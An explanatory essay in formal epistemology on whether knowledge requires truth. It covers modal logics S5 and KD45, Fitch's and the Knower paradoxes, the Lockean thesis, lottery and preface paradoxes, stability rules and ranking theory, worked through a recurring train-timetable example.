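Alternatively, an agent might count as having settled whether p only if she has high credence in the *true* answer. True Answer now holds, but the traveller becomes a counterexample to Any Answer.

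| Attitude | "Settled whether p" means | Any Answer | True Answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, θ above ½ | High credence in either answer | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| High confidence, θ above ½ | High credence in the true answer | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Credence of at least θ, with θ above 0 and at most ½ | Credence of at least θ in either answer | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
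| True confidence, p ∧ B^θ p | True confidence in either answer | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The English word "certain" behaves like the first row. As Steinert-Threlkeld points out, "Carlos is certain who won the race" can be true when Carlos is certain that Hyoung won but Maria actually won. True Answer is therefore not a plausible principle about being certain, and there is no more reason to expect it to hold for B^θ. Wang considers it an advantage of the dual-threshold logic that its attitudes to propositions and to values are both non-factive, because requiring truth only for values would create an awkward asymmetry.

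Without the truth requirement, we also learn less from the fact that someone has settled a question. If p is true, a person who knows whether p knows that p, but someone who has merely settled whether p may be highly confident that not-p. *Knowing Whether* (Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch, 2013) proves the related result that a language with only "knows whether" is less expressive than one with "knows that" on models where a world need not be accessible from itself.

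True confidence passes all three tests. If knowing whether p means knowing that p or knowing that not-p, every attitude that requires truth satisfies the premises. Kyle's derivation shows the converse, that every attitude that satisfies the premises requires truth. On that definition, accepting True Answer and Consistency is therefore equivalent to accepting the truth requirement.

The proof therefore moves the dispute from "knowing that" to "knowing whether". This helps the orthodox view a little. Anyone who says that the traveller knew her train would leave at 9:10, and who keeps Consistency, must now also say either that she knew it would leave then without knowing whether it would, or that she knew whether it would without knowing the true answer. Both sound wrong in English. But a critic who already explains away the oddness of "She knew it would, but it didn't" can try to do the same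 here, and the Javanese and Italian verbs suggest that the first option is not incoherent in every language.

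## Modal logic with and without the truth axiom

Kyle derives the truth requirement from other principles, but most logicians adopt it as an axiom, so they can remove it, keep the other axioms and work out what changes. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, includes the truth axiom, while the standard logic of belief, KD45, omits it. In the table, □ stands for the operator K in S5 and for B in KD45.

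| Label | Axiom | Condition on accessible worlds | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | None | Yes | Yes |
| T (truth) | □p → p | Every world is accessible from itself. | Yes | No |
| D (consistency) | □p → ¬□¬p | From every world, at least one world is accessible. | Yes, because of T | Yes |
| 4 (positive introspection) | □p → □□p | If v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w. | Yes | Yes |
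| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬□p → □¬□p | If v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v. | Yes | Yes |

The axiom labelled K shares its letter with the knowledge operator only by historical accident. The truth axiom, T, guarantees the consistency axiom, D, because an agent who knows only truths cannot know both p and not-p. Without T, D has to be added separately to guarantee consistency. Applied to knowledge, D is the premise that Kyle calls Consistency.

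S5 divides the worlds into groups in which every world is accessible from itself and from every other world in the group. In KD45, the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs also form such a group, but the actual world may lie outside it.

Both introspection axioms are controversial for knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic, Williamson rejects 4 because people's observations are slightly inexact, and Hintikka rejected 5. Hintikka argued that what an agent knows now is compatible with a situation in which she has learned more, but what she would know in that situation is not compatible with her present one. Accessibility would then run in only one direction, whereas in S5 it always runs in both.

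### A false belief that looks true from inside

A model with two worlds is enough to show that a false belief can meet all the conditions of KD45. The model contains only w1, where the traveller's train leaves at 9:10, and the actual world w2, where it leaves at 9:40. She believes that it leaves at 9:10, so only w1 is accessible for belief from either world. Let p be the proposition that the train leaves at 9:10.

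At w2 she believes p, which is false, and she will miss her appointment as a result. T therefore fails, but D holds because she does not also believe not-p. She believes p in w1 too, so at w2 she believes that she believes it, as 4 requires. She doesn't believe not-p in w1 either, so at w2 she believes that she doesn't believe it, as 5 requires.

She also believes that if she believes p, then p is true. In fact, every KD45 agent believes B p → p for every proposition p, even though B p → p is not a theorem of KD45. There are two cases:

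1. She believes p. Since B p → p follows from p, she believes that too.
2. She does not believe p. By 5, she believes ¬B p. Since B p → p follows from ¬B p (an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true in classical logic), she believes that too.

The condition for 5 explains why this works. If v is accessible from w, letting u be v in the condition makes v accessible from itself. The truth axiom therefore holds at every world compatible with the agent's beliefs, though it can fail at other worlds.

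So a non-factive attitude can look factive to the person who has it. Her conviction that she could not have this attitude toward a falsehood is no evidence that she couldn't. KD45 agents are also less modest than many people. An author may believe each statement in her book and still believe that at least one is wrong, but a KD45 agent cannot, because all her beliefs are true at every world she leaves open.

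### Fitch's argument

In 1945 Alonzo Church, as an anonymous referee, sent Frederic Fitch an argument that if any truth is unknown, some truth is unknowable. Fitch published it in 1963. The argument is a problem for philosophies that tie truth to what people could find out, such as Michael Dummett's view that any truth can be verified.

In this argument, K p means that someone at some time knows p. Suppose that a coin landed heads and nobody ever finds out. If p is "the coin landed heads", then "p and nobody ever knows p" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets out the proof that nobody could know this conjunction. In outline:

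1. Someone knows that p and that nobody ever knows p: K(p ∧ ¬K p). (Supposition)
2. K p and K ¬K p. (From 1, because whoever knows a conjunction knows both parts)
3. ¬K p. (From K ¬K p, by T)

Line 3 contradicts K p in line 2, so the supposition is impossible. Anyone who thinks that every truth *can* be known must therefore accept that every truth *is* known by somebody at some time, including how every unobserved coin landed.

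T is needed only at line 3. That step fails for belief, since a person might wrongly believe that she doesn't believe p. But in KD45, consistency (D) and positive introspection (4) give the same result without T. An agent who believes "p and I don't believe p" believes p and also believes that she doesn't believe it. By 4, she believes that she does believe p, so her beliefs are contradictory, which D rules out. So if a KD45 agent could believe any given truth, she would already believe every truth.

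San, in *Fitch's Paradox and Level-Bridging Principles*, calls the principle B ¬B p → ¬B p negative infallibility and doubts that it holds for real people. In an example he takes from Daniel Greco, a man called John sincerely defends the view that women and men are equally intelligent. Yet he rarely thinks that the women he knows are as intelligent as the men, and he is more surprised when a woman has an interesting idea than when a man does. John seems to believe that women are less intelligent while believing that he does not believe it.

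San proves that denying that knowledge is factive, or that beliefs are negatively infallible, is not enough to avoid Fitch's conclusion. He considers what he calls level-bridging principles, which connect different numbers of repetitions of an operator. For example, T connects K p with p, and 4 connects K p with K K p. He assumes that the attitude is consistent, that it extends to whatever follows logically from its object, and that theorems are necessary. If every truth is a possible object of the attitude, then any principle connecting levels one step apart makes the attitude equivalent to truth. In the case of belief, all and only truths would be believed. A principle connecting levels n steps apart makes the attitude repeated n times equivalent to truth.

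The principle K K p → K p, for example, is an instance of T, but someone who thinks people can know falsehoods might still want to keep it. On San's assumptions, it is enough to restore Fitch's conclusion. A critic of the truth requirement who wants every truth to be knowable must therefore reject either every principle of this type or one of San's assumptions. A quasi-factivist who already rejects Consistency can escape the theorem.

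San's theorem applies even to some logics in which an agent can consistently believe a sentence of the form "p, but I don't know or believe p", which resembles Moore's remark about the rain. This corrects many philosophers' explanation of Fitch's result, which is that nobody can know or believe such a sentence.

### The Knower paradox

T is also a premise in a paradox about a self-referential sentence. The operator K must be followed by a sentence, so it can't easily express "John didn't know the first thing he said yesterday" or "Sally knows everything that John knows". To express these, a language needs a predicate, "knows", that applies to names of sentences. If the language also has enough arithmetic to encode its own sentences, it contains a sentence g equivalent to "She does not know g".

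Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, derives a contradiction from three principles. Knowledge is factive, the agent can know that it is, and she can know whatever follows by logic or arithmetic from a single thing she knows. In simplified form, the derivation is:

1. If she knows g, then g is true. (Factivity)
2. Line 1 implies g. (Suppose she knows g. By line 1, g is true, so she does not know it. This is a contradiction, so she does not know g, which is equivalent to g.)
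3. She knows line 1. (Knowledge of factivity)
4. She knows g. (From 2 and 3, by closure)
5. So g is true, and she does not know it. (From 1 and 4)

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. The closure principle is weak because it never requires her to combine two things she knows, so the lottery objections to closure under conjunction don't affect it.

Jerzak reports that nobody seriously considers giving up factivity here, and that philosophers have mostly argued about whether to reject closure or knowledge of factivity. He keeps all three principles and blames classical logic. In his theory, a sentence can have the value 1, 0 or ½, and the negation of a sentence with value ½ also has value ½. The sentence g has value ½, like the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". So although supposing that she knows g leads to a contradiction, it doesn't follow that "She does not know g" has value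 1, and the derivation fails at line 2.

This solution has drawbacks. In the three-valued logic Jerzak starts from, even "if p, then p" is not always valid for the ordinary conditional, so he has to state factivity with a special conditional developed by Hartry Field. His closure principle also excludes some classical reasoning about sentences that involve truth or knowledge, though reasoning about pure arithmetic stays classical. Jerzak thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting for ordinary language but leaves the question open for mathematical knowledge.

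Giving up factivity would stop the derivation at line 4, because the agent could then know g although g is false. But Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that belief leads to a similar paradox without the truth axiom. Bolander lists the assumptions in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*. The agent believes the theorems of arithmetic and the consequences of her beliefs, has positive introspection and never believes a contradiction. She also believes, of each sentence, that it is true if she believes it.

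The contradiction comes from a sentence b equivalent to "She does not believe b". Since she believes that b is true if she believes it, she can reason as in line 2 and come to believe b. By introspection, she believes that she believes b. But given the equivalence, she also believes that she does not believe b, so her beliefs are inconsistent. As in Fitch's argument, positive introspection and consistency replace T. She only has to believe in her own correctness, as every KD45 agent does, and that belief does not have to be true.

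KD45 avoids the paradox only because its language cannot form the sentence b. Perlis (1988) shows in *Languages with self-reference II* that modal logics are no safer than theories with a predicate once they allow the same kind of self-reference. Another solution is to apply the axioms only to some sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that the axioms for both knowledge and belief are consistent with arithmetic if the attitude predicate applies only to particular sentences, never to a variable that ranges over sentences. As Bolander explains, this allows "The agent knows Mike's telephone number" but excludes "The user believes that the system utters only what it believes". Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus later extended the result to cover the second example. These restrictions keep both factive knowledge and non-factive belief consistent, so they give no reason to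 prefer one to the other.

### Can knowledge be defined from belief?

If knowledge were true belief, T would follow from the definition, but Dharmottara's mirage is a counterexample to that definition. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, ask whether the axioms can rule it out. They combine KD45 belief with several logics of knowledge and add two linking principles: people believe what they know (K p → B p), and when they believe something, they know that they believe it (B p → K B p).

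They distinguish three notions of definability:

- Knowledge is *explicitly* definable if the combined logic has a theorem of the form K p ↔ δ, where δ doesn't contain K.
- Knowledge is *implicitly* definable if the worlds, the facts and the agent's beliefs fix what she knows. Two models that agree on all of these cannot then differ about knowledge.
- Knowledge is *reducible* to belief if adding a definition of K to the logic of belief yields every theorem of the combined logic, without adding any new theorems about belief alone.

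Explicit definability is equivalent to the other two together. The results differ between S5 and S4.4, a weaker logic that has T and 4 but limits negative introspection to truths. In S4.4, if p is true and the agent doesn't know it, she knows that she doesn't.

| | S5 knowledge | S4.4 knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly definable | No | No |
| Implicitly definable | Yes | No |
| Reducible to belief | No | Yes, as true belief |

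The traveller's two worlds illustrate implicit definability in S5. Given her beliefs, the linking principles allow only one accessibility relation for knowledge. Two worlds are accessible from each other exactly when she has the same beliefs in both. She believes p in w1 and in w2, so both worlds are accessible for knowledge from each. She therefore doesn't know p in either world, although her belief is true in w1.

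This conception of knowledge is demanding. The two travellers had equally good timetables, but only one's train left at 9:10. Even she did not know that it would leave then if the model includes a world where she has the same beliefs and is wrong.

Knowledge, however, cannot be explicitly defined in terms of truth and belief. We can add to the model a third world, u, where p is true and from which only u is accessible, for both knowledge and belief. The agent knows p in u but not in w1. Yet the two worlds agree on every sentence about whether p is true and what she believes, including what she believes about her beliefs. So no such sentence is equivalent to K p, even though the pattern of accessibility fixes her knowledge.

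In S4.4, the definition K p ↔ (p ∧ B p) reduces knowledge to true belief. Adding it to KD45 yields all the axioms of S4.4 and both linking principles. In terms of worlds, the accessibility relation for knowledge is the one for belief, with every world also accessible from itself. The traveller then knows p in w1 but not in w2. At w2 she wrongly believes that she knows p, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. Knowledge defined as true belief therefore fails to satisfy S5. If we insist on full negative introspection, B p → p becomes a theorem, and the agent can no longer have false beliefs.

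The same example shows why S4.4 does not implicitly define knowledge. At w1 the traveller knows p if knowledge is true belief, but not on the S5 interpretation, although both interpretations satisfy the S4.4 axioms with the same beliefs. The combined logic does not explicitly define knowledge as true belief either, since K p ↔ (p ∧ B p) is not a theorem unless it is added as an axiom.

Halpern and colleagues take the reduction to suggest that neither S4.4 nor any weaker logic is a good candidate for the "true" logic of knowledge, because such a logic can't distinguish knowledge from true belief. That seems too quick, since knowledge and true belief may share all the properties that S4.4 describes and differ in some other way, such as how the agent came by her belief. The result shows that the axioms are an incomplete account of knowledge, but not that any of them is false.

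Adding justification does not automatically help either. Halpern and colleagues prove that S5 knowledge is not reducible to belief and justification if each has only its own axioms, with none connecting the two. They also suggest that a true belief in p involves luck if the logic would have allowed the agent to believe p falsely. Adding B p → p to KD45 rules out such luck and turns the logic into S5. The agent already believed every instance of this axiom in KD45, and adding it makes those beliefs true.

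### Choosing which axiom to give up

Proofs like these show which principles are incompatible, but not which to reject. Wolfgang Lenzen proposed another linking principle, that whoever believes p believes that she knows it (B p → B K p). This is plausible for people with firm convictions. Suppose someone believes p without knowing it. By Lenzen's principle, she believes that she knows p. By negative introspection for knowledge, she knows that she doesn't know p, and since people believe what they know, she also believes that she doesn't know it. If beliefs are consistent, she can't believe both, so belief and knowledge are the same. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann proved this in 1986, and in 1993 Wiebe van der Hoek showed that the result needs all four principles.

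Giving up any one of the four principles therefore restores the difference between knowledge and belief, and which one to give up depends on whom the model describes. People often think they know something when they don't, as the traveller did about her train's departure time, so negative introspection seems the obvious principle to give up in a logic of human knowledge. Economists and computer scientists who study ideal reasoners with a complete view of their own information have better reason to keep it.

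## Probability thresholds for propositions

The logics of belief in the last section divide worlds into those compatible with an agent's beliefs and those that are not. Credences carry more information, and the simplest way to get from credences to beliefs is to choose a threshold. Richard Foley defended this idea in the early 1990s and called it the Lockean thesis, after remarks in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. The thesis is that it is rational to believe p if and only if it is rational to have a high enough credence in p. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, distinguishes this thesis from Foley's further claim that believing something is just being confident enough of it. Philosophers who think that belief and credence are different attitudes typically reject both.

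Silva reports little agreement about the threshold, except that it lies between one half and 1. In the strong version of the thesis, the same threshold applies to all rational agents in all circumstances. In the weak version, every rational agent has some threshold, which may change with the situation. Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst defend versions in which the threshold depends on how much the agent values true beliefs and dislikes false ones. For example, if a false belief is 19 times as bad as a true one is good, believing p has positive expected value exactly when the agent's credence in p is above 0.95.

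### The laws of B^θ

A Lockean agent with threshold θ believes p, written B^θ p, when her credence in p is at least θ. Wang proves the following laws for B^θ, and the proofs given here are shorter than Wang's.

| Law | In symbols | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering | B^α p → B^β p, if β ≤ α | A credence of at least α is also at least β. |
| Exclusion | B^α p → ¬B^β ¬p, if α + β > 1 | The credences in p and ¬p add up to 1. |
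| Implication | B^α(p → q) ∧ B^β p → B^(α+β−1) q, if α + β ≥ 1 | Wherever q is false, p or p → q is false too. Their negations have credences of at most 1 − β and 1 − α, so ¬q has at most 2 − α − β. |
| Addition | B^α p ∧ B^β q → B^(α+β)(p ∨ q), if p and q exclude each other | The credences in p and q add up. |

Exclusion implies that p and not-p cannot both pass a threshold above one half. The Implication law limits how far credence can fall from premises to conclusion. Suppose the traveller has credence 0.95 that her train leaves at 9:10, and 0.9 that if it does, she will be on time for her appointment. Then her credence that she will be on time must be at least 0.85. If she is certain of the "if" sentence, her credence in the conclusion must be at least as high as her credence that the train leaves at 9:10. For the same reason, she must be at least as confident of any logical consequence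 of p as she is of p.

The same reasoning applies to conjunctions. If an agent has credence of at least α in p and at least β in q, her credence in "p and q" is at least α + β − 1. Each new conjunct can therefore lower the guaranteed minimum by as much as the agent doubts it.

The law B^θ p → p fails for every θ, since even a perfectly rational agent can have credence 1 in a falsehood. Suppose a pointer spins and stops at a random point on a circle. There are infinitely many equally likely points, so each has probability 0. Wherever the pointer stops, a perfectly rational observer had credence 1 beforehand that it would not stop there. Joseph Halpern argued in 1991 that knowledge should not be identified with belief of probability 1, and Wang cites his paper in support of the non-factive reading.

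### Belief as willingness to bet

*Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne 2014) uses the letter K for probability 1, and this K obeys the truth axiom because the paper allows only finitely many worlds and gives each a probability above 0. If p is false at the actual world, then not-p has a probability above 0, so p cannot have probability 1. Wolfgang Lenzen, who first worked out a logic of this kind, allowed worlds of probability 0, so in his system people can be convinced of falsehoods. Van Eijck and Renne attribute their choice to personal preference and say that switching between the two is trivial. That propositions with probability 1 are true therefore follows from an assumption about the worlds in the model, not from the laws of probability alone.

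Their agent believes p if her credence in p is strictly greater than a threshold c. To see why they call this willingness to bet, let c be two thirds and suppose she can stake $2 and get back $3 if p is true. If her credence in p is x, her expected profit is 3x − 2 dollars. This is positive exactly when x is greater than two thirds, so she believes p exactly when she expects to profit from the bet.

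Suppose that three equally good horses run a race and that c is one half. The agent is willing to bet against any one horse, since each has a two-thirds chance of losing. But she isn't willing to bet that the first and second will both lose, because that happens only if the third wins. So she believes that the first horse will lose and that the second will lose, but she does not believe the conjunction. Van Eijck and Renne take no side in the philosophical dispute about such cases, though they see nothing paradoxical in a conjunction being less probable than its parts.

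Belief in their logic has much in common with belief in KD45. It is consistent for any c of at least one half, and the agent is certain of what she believes and of what she does not believe. This introspection holds because her credences are the same in all the worlds she can't tell apart. (Wang's models allow credences to vary between worlds, so introspection can fail there.)

For a threshold c of one half, van Eijck and Renne give a complete list of axioms, following Lenzen. The most complicated axiom comes from a theorem by Dana Scott. Suppose an agent is certain that at least as many of the sentences q₁ to qₘ are true as of the sentences p₁ to pₘ. If she has credence above one half in p₁ and at least one half in each of the other p's, then she has credence above one half in at least one of the q's. This is because her expected number of true p's is greater than m/2, and her expected number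 of true q's must be at least as high, which is impossible if she has credence of one half or less in every q. Van Eijck and Renne left open which axioms are needed for higher thresholds.

### Lotteries and prefaces

The horse race is a small version of a paradox that Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, an agent has credence 0.99 that any given ticket will lose. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, she believes of each ticket that it will lose. But she is certain that one will win, so her credence that all of them will lose is 0. She therefore knows that her beliefs can't all be true, although no two of them contradict each other. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same thing happens at 0.999 with a thousand tickets.

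This is the worst case the laws of probability allow, since each conjunct lowers the credence in the conjunction by the full doubt about that conjunct. The agent can believe that five particular tickets will all lose (credence 0.95) but not that six will (0.94).

David Makinson's preface paradox concerns an author who believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes fifty independent statements and she has credence 0.99 in each. Her credence that all fifty are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. At a belief threshold of 0.95, she believes neither that the book is free of errors nor that it contains one. If the book has 300 such statements, her credence that they are all true drops to about 0.05, so she believes each statement while also believing that at least one is false.

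Silva uses the lottery paradox against the Lockean claim that high credence is sufficient for rational belief, and the preface paradox against the claim that it is necessary. Both arguments assume that rational belief is closed under conjunction. If high credence were sufficient, it would be rational to believe of each lottery ticket that it loses, and therefore that every ticket loses. In the preface case, if it is rational for an author to believe each statement in her book, it is also rational for her to believe their conjunction, in which her credence is low.

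Unlike a KD45 agent, an introspective threshold agent can be like this author. She trusts each of her beliefs, because her credence in the conditional "If I believe p, then p is true" reaches the threshold for every p. The proof uses the same two cases as the KD45 proof. If she believes p, her credence in the conditional equals her credence in p, and if she doesn't, it is 1. But in the lottery, her credence in the conjunction of these conditionals for all 100 tickets is 0, so she does not trust her beliefs all together.

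Adding a truth requirement does not restore closure. Suppose ticket 1 is going to win. The agent then has true confidence (p ∧ B^0.95 p) that each of the other 99 tickets will lose. It is also true that all 99 will lose, but her credence in this is only 0.01.

### Giving up closure

Kyburg concluded that rational beliefs need not be closed under conjunction, and Foley agreed. The main attraction of this response is that it accounts for the way risk accumulates. In Silva's example, twelve independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, but their conjunction has a probability of about 0.28. If rational beliefs were closed under conjunction, it could be rational to believe something that one can see is probably false.

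The drawback is that a rational person can knowingly have beliefs that can't all be true. It also becomes less clear what entitles people to draw conclusions from several beliefs at once. According to *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017), Foley responds by separating belief from deductive reasoning and requiring closure only for deductive reasoning.

By the laws above, an agent with credence 0.999 in each of fifty premises has credence of at least 0.95 in their conjunction, however the premises are related. She can therefore use them all in one argument even if her threshold is 0.95. An agent who gives up closure can still make long arguments, but she must keep track of how doubtful the premises are. Shaffer's objection that people would constantly have to check for accumulated errors therefore has some force here too.

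Some philosophers have tried to keep closure by making an exception for lottery beliefs. Igor Douven proposed that high credence justifies belief unless the proposition belongs to a "self-undermining" set. Every member of such a set has credence above the threshold, but its credence would fall to or below the threshold given that the other members are true. In a lottery, the propositions that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on form such a set.

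Kevin Korb showed that this exception covers nearly everything. Suppose the traveller has credence 0.95 in p, the proposition that her train leaves at 9:10. For each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery, consider the sentence "Either the train doesn't leave at 9:10 or this ticket loses." Each sentence is at least 99% probable. But if they are all true, the train can't leave at 9:10, because one of the tickets wins. And if p and all but one of the sentences are true, the remaining sentence is false. So p belongs to a self-undermining set, and the traveller is not permitted to believe it. The same argument works for any proposition she is less than certain of.

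Rejecting closure also leaves the problem of statistical evidence unsolved. Lara Buchak argues that bare statistics cannot justify outright belief, while a witness's testimony can, even if both support the same credence. Her example, about a bus that hit a parked car, has the same structure as the Blue Cab experiment and Turri's lottery experiment. If she is right, no rule based only on a person's credence in p can determine whether that person should believe p.

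### Requiring stability

Hannes Leitgeb's 2013 stability rule keeps closure by requiring more than a high credence for belief. For a threshold t of at least one half, a proposition is stable if its probability stays above t whenever the agent learns something that is compatible with it and had a probability above 0. The agent believes exactly what follows from the strongest stable proposition. Her beliefs are closed because they all follow from one proposition that could be true.

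Suppose another traveller with an old timetable has credence 0.5 that her train leaves at 9:10, 0.3 that it leaves at 9:40, and 0.2 that it leaves at 10:10. If t is one half, the relevant propositions compare as follows.

| Proposition | Credence | Lowest credence after compatible news | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves at 9:10 | 0.5 | 0.5 (no news) | No |
| It does not leave at 9:40 | 0.7 | 0.4 (it does not leave at 9:10) | No |
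| It leaves before ten | 0.8 | 0.6 (it does not leave at 9:10) | Yes |
| It leaves by 10:10 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The strongest stable proposition is that the train leaves before ten, so she believes this and whatever follows from it. By contrast, a Lockean agent with the same credences and a threshold of 0.7 believes that the train leaves before ten and that it does not leave at 9:40. These two beliefs entail that the train leaves at 9:10, but the Lockean agent does not believe that.

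Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out exactly when Lockean beliefs are closed. They assume finitely many worlds, each with a probability above 0, and call a world a step if there are less probable worlds and it is more probable than all of them together. Some threshold gives closed beliefs that go beyond logical truths if and only if there is a step. The traveller with the old timetable has a step at 9:40, since 0.3 is greater than 0.2, but none at 9:10, since 0.5 is not greater than 0.3 + 0.2. Her beliefs are therefore closed for thresholds above 0.7 and up to 0.8. Above 0.8, she believes only that the train leaves by 10:10, which is true in every world of the model.

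Learning from evidence can also make beliefs closed. Flaminio and colleagues study a cautious form of learning that raises the credence in a new proposition only as far as the threshold and rescales the rest. Suppose the traveller's threshold is 0.7 and a friend tells her that the train leaves at 9:10. Her credence in that proposition rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and her credences in the other two possibilities fall from 0.3 to 0.18 and from 0.2 to 0.12. She now believes exactly what follows from the train's leaving at 9:10, so her beliefs are closed.

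A stable belief can be false. The traveller from the first section has credence 0.95 that her train leaves at 9:10, and news compatible with that time can only raise her credence or leave it the same. Her belief is therefore stable, even though the train leaves at 9:40. News incompatible with a 9:10 departure could lower her credence, but the definition of stability excludes such news.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes a proposition that is stable by itself from one that is stable relative to a whole set of beliefs, and her case also illustrates this difference. Since she believes that the train leaves at 9:10, she also believes, with credence 0.96, that it does not leave at 9:40. If she learned that it does not leave at 9:10, her credence in this second belief would fall to 0.2, so the belief is not stable by itself. But Leitgeb's theory only requires her credence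 to stay high enough when she learns something compatible with all her beliefs, and this news contradicts her belief that the train leaves at 9:10.

### What stability costs

In the fair lottery, no belief that a particular ticket will lose is stable. If the agent learned that the winner was ticket 1 or ticket 2, her credence that ticket 1 loses would fall to one half. So she can't believe of any ticket that it will lose, which may seem right. But this result depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. If she distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" from "another ticket wins", she can believe that ticket 1 will lose.

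The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formal representations of belief gives a more troubling example from Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin. A doctor thinks her patient has a probability of ½ of surviving exactly one month, ¼ of surviving exactly two, ⅛ of surviving exactly three, and so on. She is more than 99.9% confident that he will live no more than a year. But for any n, if she believed he would live at most n months, learning that he would live at least n would reduce her credence in this to exactly one half. She therefore can't believe any upper limit on how long he will live. Yet if she moves even a tiny amount of probability from the third month to the first, she can believe that he will die within two months.

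Flaminio and colleagues' results point to a related problem. The less specific the strongest proposition an agent believes, the more confident of it she has to be. If it leaves n worlds open, her credence in it must be greater than n/(n + 1), so she needs more than two thirds with two worlds open and more than 99% with 99.

Changes of belief cause further trouble. According to AGM, the standard theory of belief revision (named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson), an agent who learns something compatible with her beliefs should not give any of them up. The traveller with the old timetable believes that her train leaves before ten, with credence 0.8. If she learns that it doesn't leave at 9:10, AGM requires her to keep this belief and conclude that the train leaves at 9:40. But her credence in both propositions is now 0.6, so the threshold for belief must fall from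 0.8 to 0.6. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, finds it hard to see why such a shift would be rational unless one already accepts AGM.

The shift belongs to Leitgeb's later theory, the Humean thesis, which requires an agent's strongest belief to be stable but doesn't require it to be the strongest stable proposition. Mierzewski keeps the stricter rule from 2013 and applies it again each time the agent updates her credences. He characterises exactly which changes of belief can result. These changes do not always satisfy the AGM postulates, and they allow very little reasoning by cases.

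An example shows how reasoning by cases can fail. Someone doesn't know whether it is a weekday or a weekend. She has credence 0.3 in "weekday and the train is on time", 0.2 in "weekday and late", 0.3 in "weekend and on time" and 0.2 in "weekend and late". If she learned that it was a weekday, or that it was a weekend, her credence that the train is on time would be 0.6, and she would believe it. At present she doesn't believe it, although her credence is already 0.6. Her credence would stay at 0.6 if she learned that it is either a weekday and the train is on time or a weekend and the train is late. But it would fall to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, if she learned that it is a weekday or the train is late, or both.

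*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the stability requirement. It disputes that rational beliefs should survive new information in this way, and it objects that the requirement implausibly limits what people can believe at a single time.

Lin and Kelly replace stability with a rule about ratios. An agent rules out a possibility if some other possibility is more than t times as probable, and believes whatever is true in all the remaining ones. If the doctor sets t at 1,023, she rules out every lifespan of eleven months or more, because one month is at least 1,024 times as probable. She then believes that her patient will live for at most ten months. Her beliefs are closed, and learning something new does not change the ratios between the possibilities it leaves open. In a fair lottery, though, all the ratios are 1, so an agent still can't believe of any particular ticket that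 it will lose.

### Requiring certainty

A simpler way to keep closure is to set θ at 1. If p and q both have probability 1, so does "p and q". Peter Gärdenfors proved that beliefs of probability 1 also satisfy AGM if the agent updates by conditioning on propositions whose prior probability was above 0.

Roorda objected in 1995 that this makes belief far too demanding. People believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States, but are less sure of it than of the tautology that he either was or was not a president. If they gave it credence 1, they should accept a bet that pays a dollar if it is true and costs them a million if it is false. They could also never change their minds, because no evidence with a probability above 0 can lower a credence of 1. In our example, the traveller with credence 0.95 in 9:10 would believe only that her train leaves by 10:10.

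Even certainty (probability 1) does not preserve closure for every infinite collection of beliefs. For each exact point on the circle, the observer of the spinning pointer is certain that it won't stop there. But the pointer has to stop somewhere, so these infinitely many beliefs can't all be true.

### Degrees that do not add up

Closure under conjunction fails for credences because the chances of error add up, but other measures of confidence behave differently. In possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, each world has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and in a finite model, at least one world has degree 1. A proposition is as possible as the most possible world where it is true. Its degree of necessity is 1 minus the degree of possibility of its negation.

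Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory assigns each world a rank, either a whole number or infinity, that measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it. Worlds she does not disbelieve have rank 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among the worlds where it is true. The strength of her belief in p is the rank of not-p minus the rank of p, and she believes p if this difference is positive.

For the traveller with the old timetable, we might give the three departure times degrees of possibility 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and ranks 0, 1 and 2.

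| Proposition | Credence | Necessity | Strength of belief (ranks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves before ten | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| It does not leave at 9:40 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Both, so it leaves at 9:10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The credence in the conjunction is lower than the credence in either part, but the conjunction's necessity and strength equal those of the weaker part. Credence depends on the total probability of the worlds where a proposition is false, whereas necessity and strength depend only on the most plausible of those worlds. The most plausible world where a conjunction is false is also the most plausible world where one of its parts is false. So any positive threshold for necessity or strength gives the traveller an attitude that is graded and closed under conjunction. The attitude is still non-factive, since the train may leave at 9:40 or 10:10.

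Ranks also avoid Roorda's objection about changing one's mind. If the traveller learns that the train does not leave at 9:10, she subtracts 1 from the ranks of the other two worlds, so 9:40 now has rank 0 and 10:10 has rank 1. She now believes that the train leaves at 9:40. Franz Huber interprets the rank of a proposition as the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it before the agent stopped disbelieving it.

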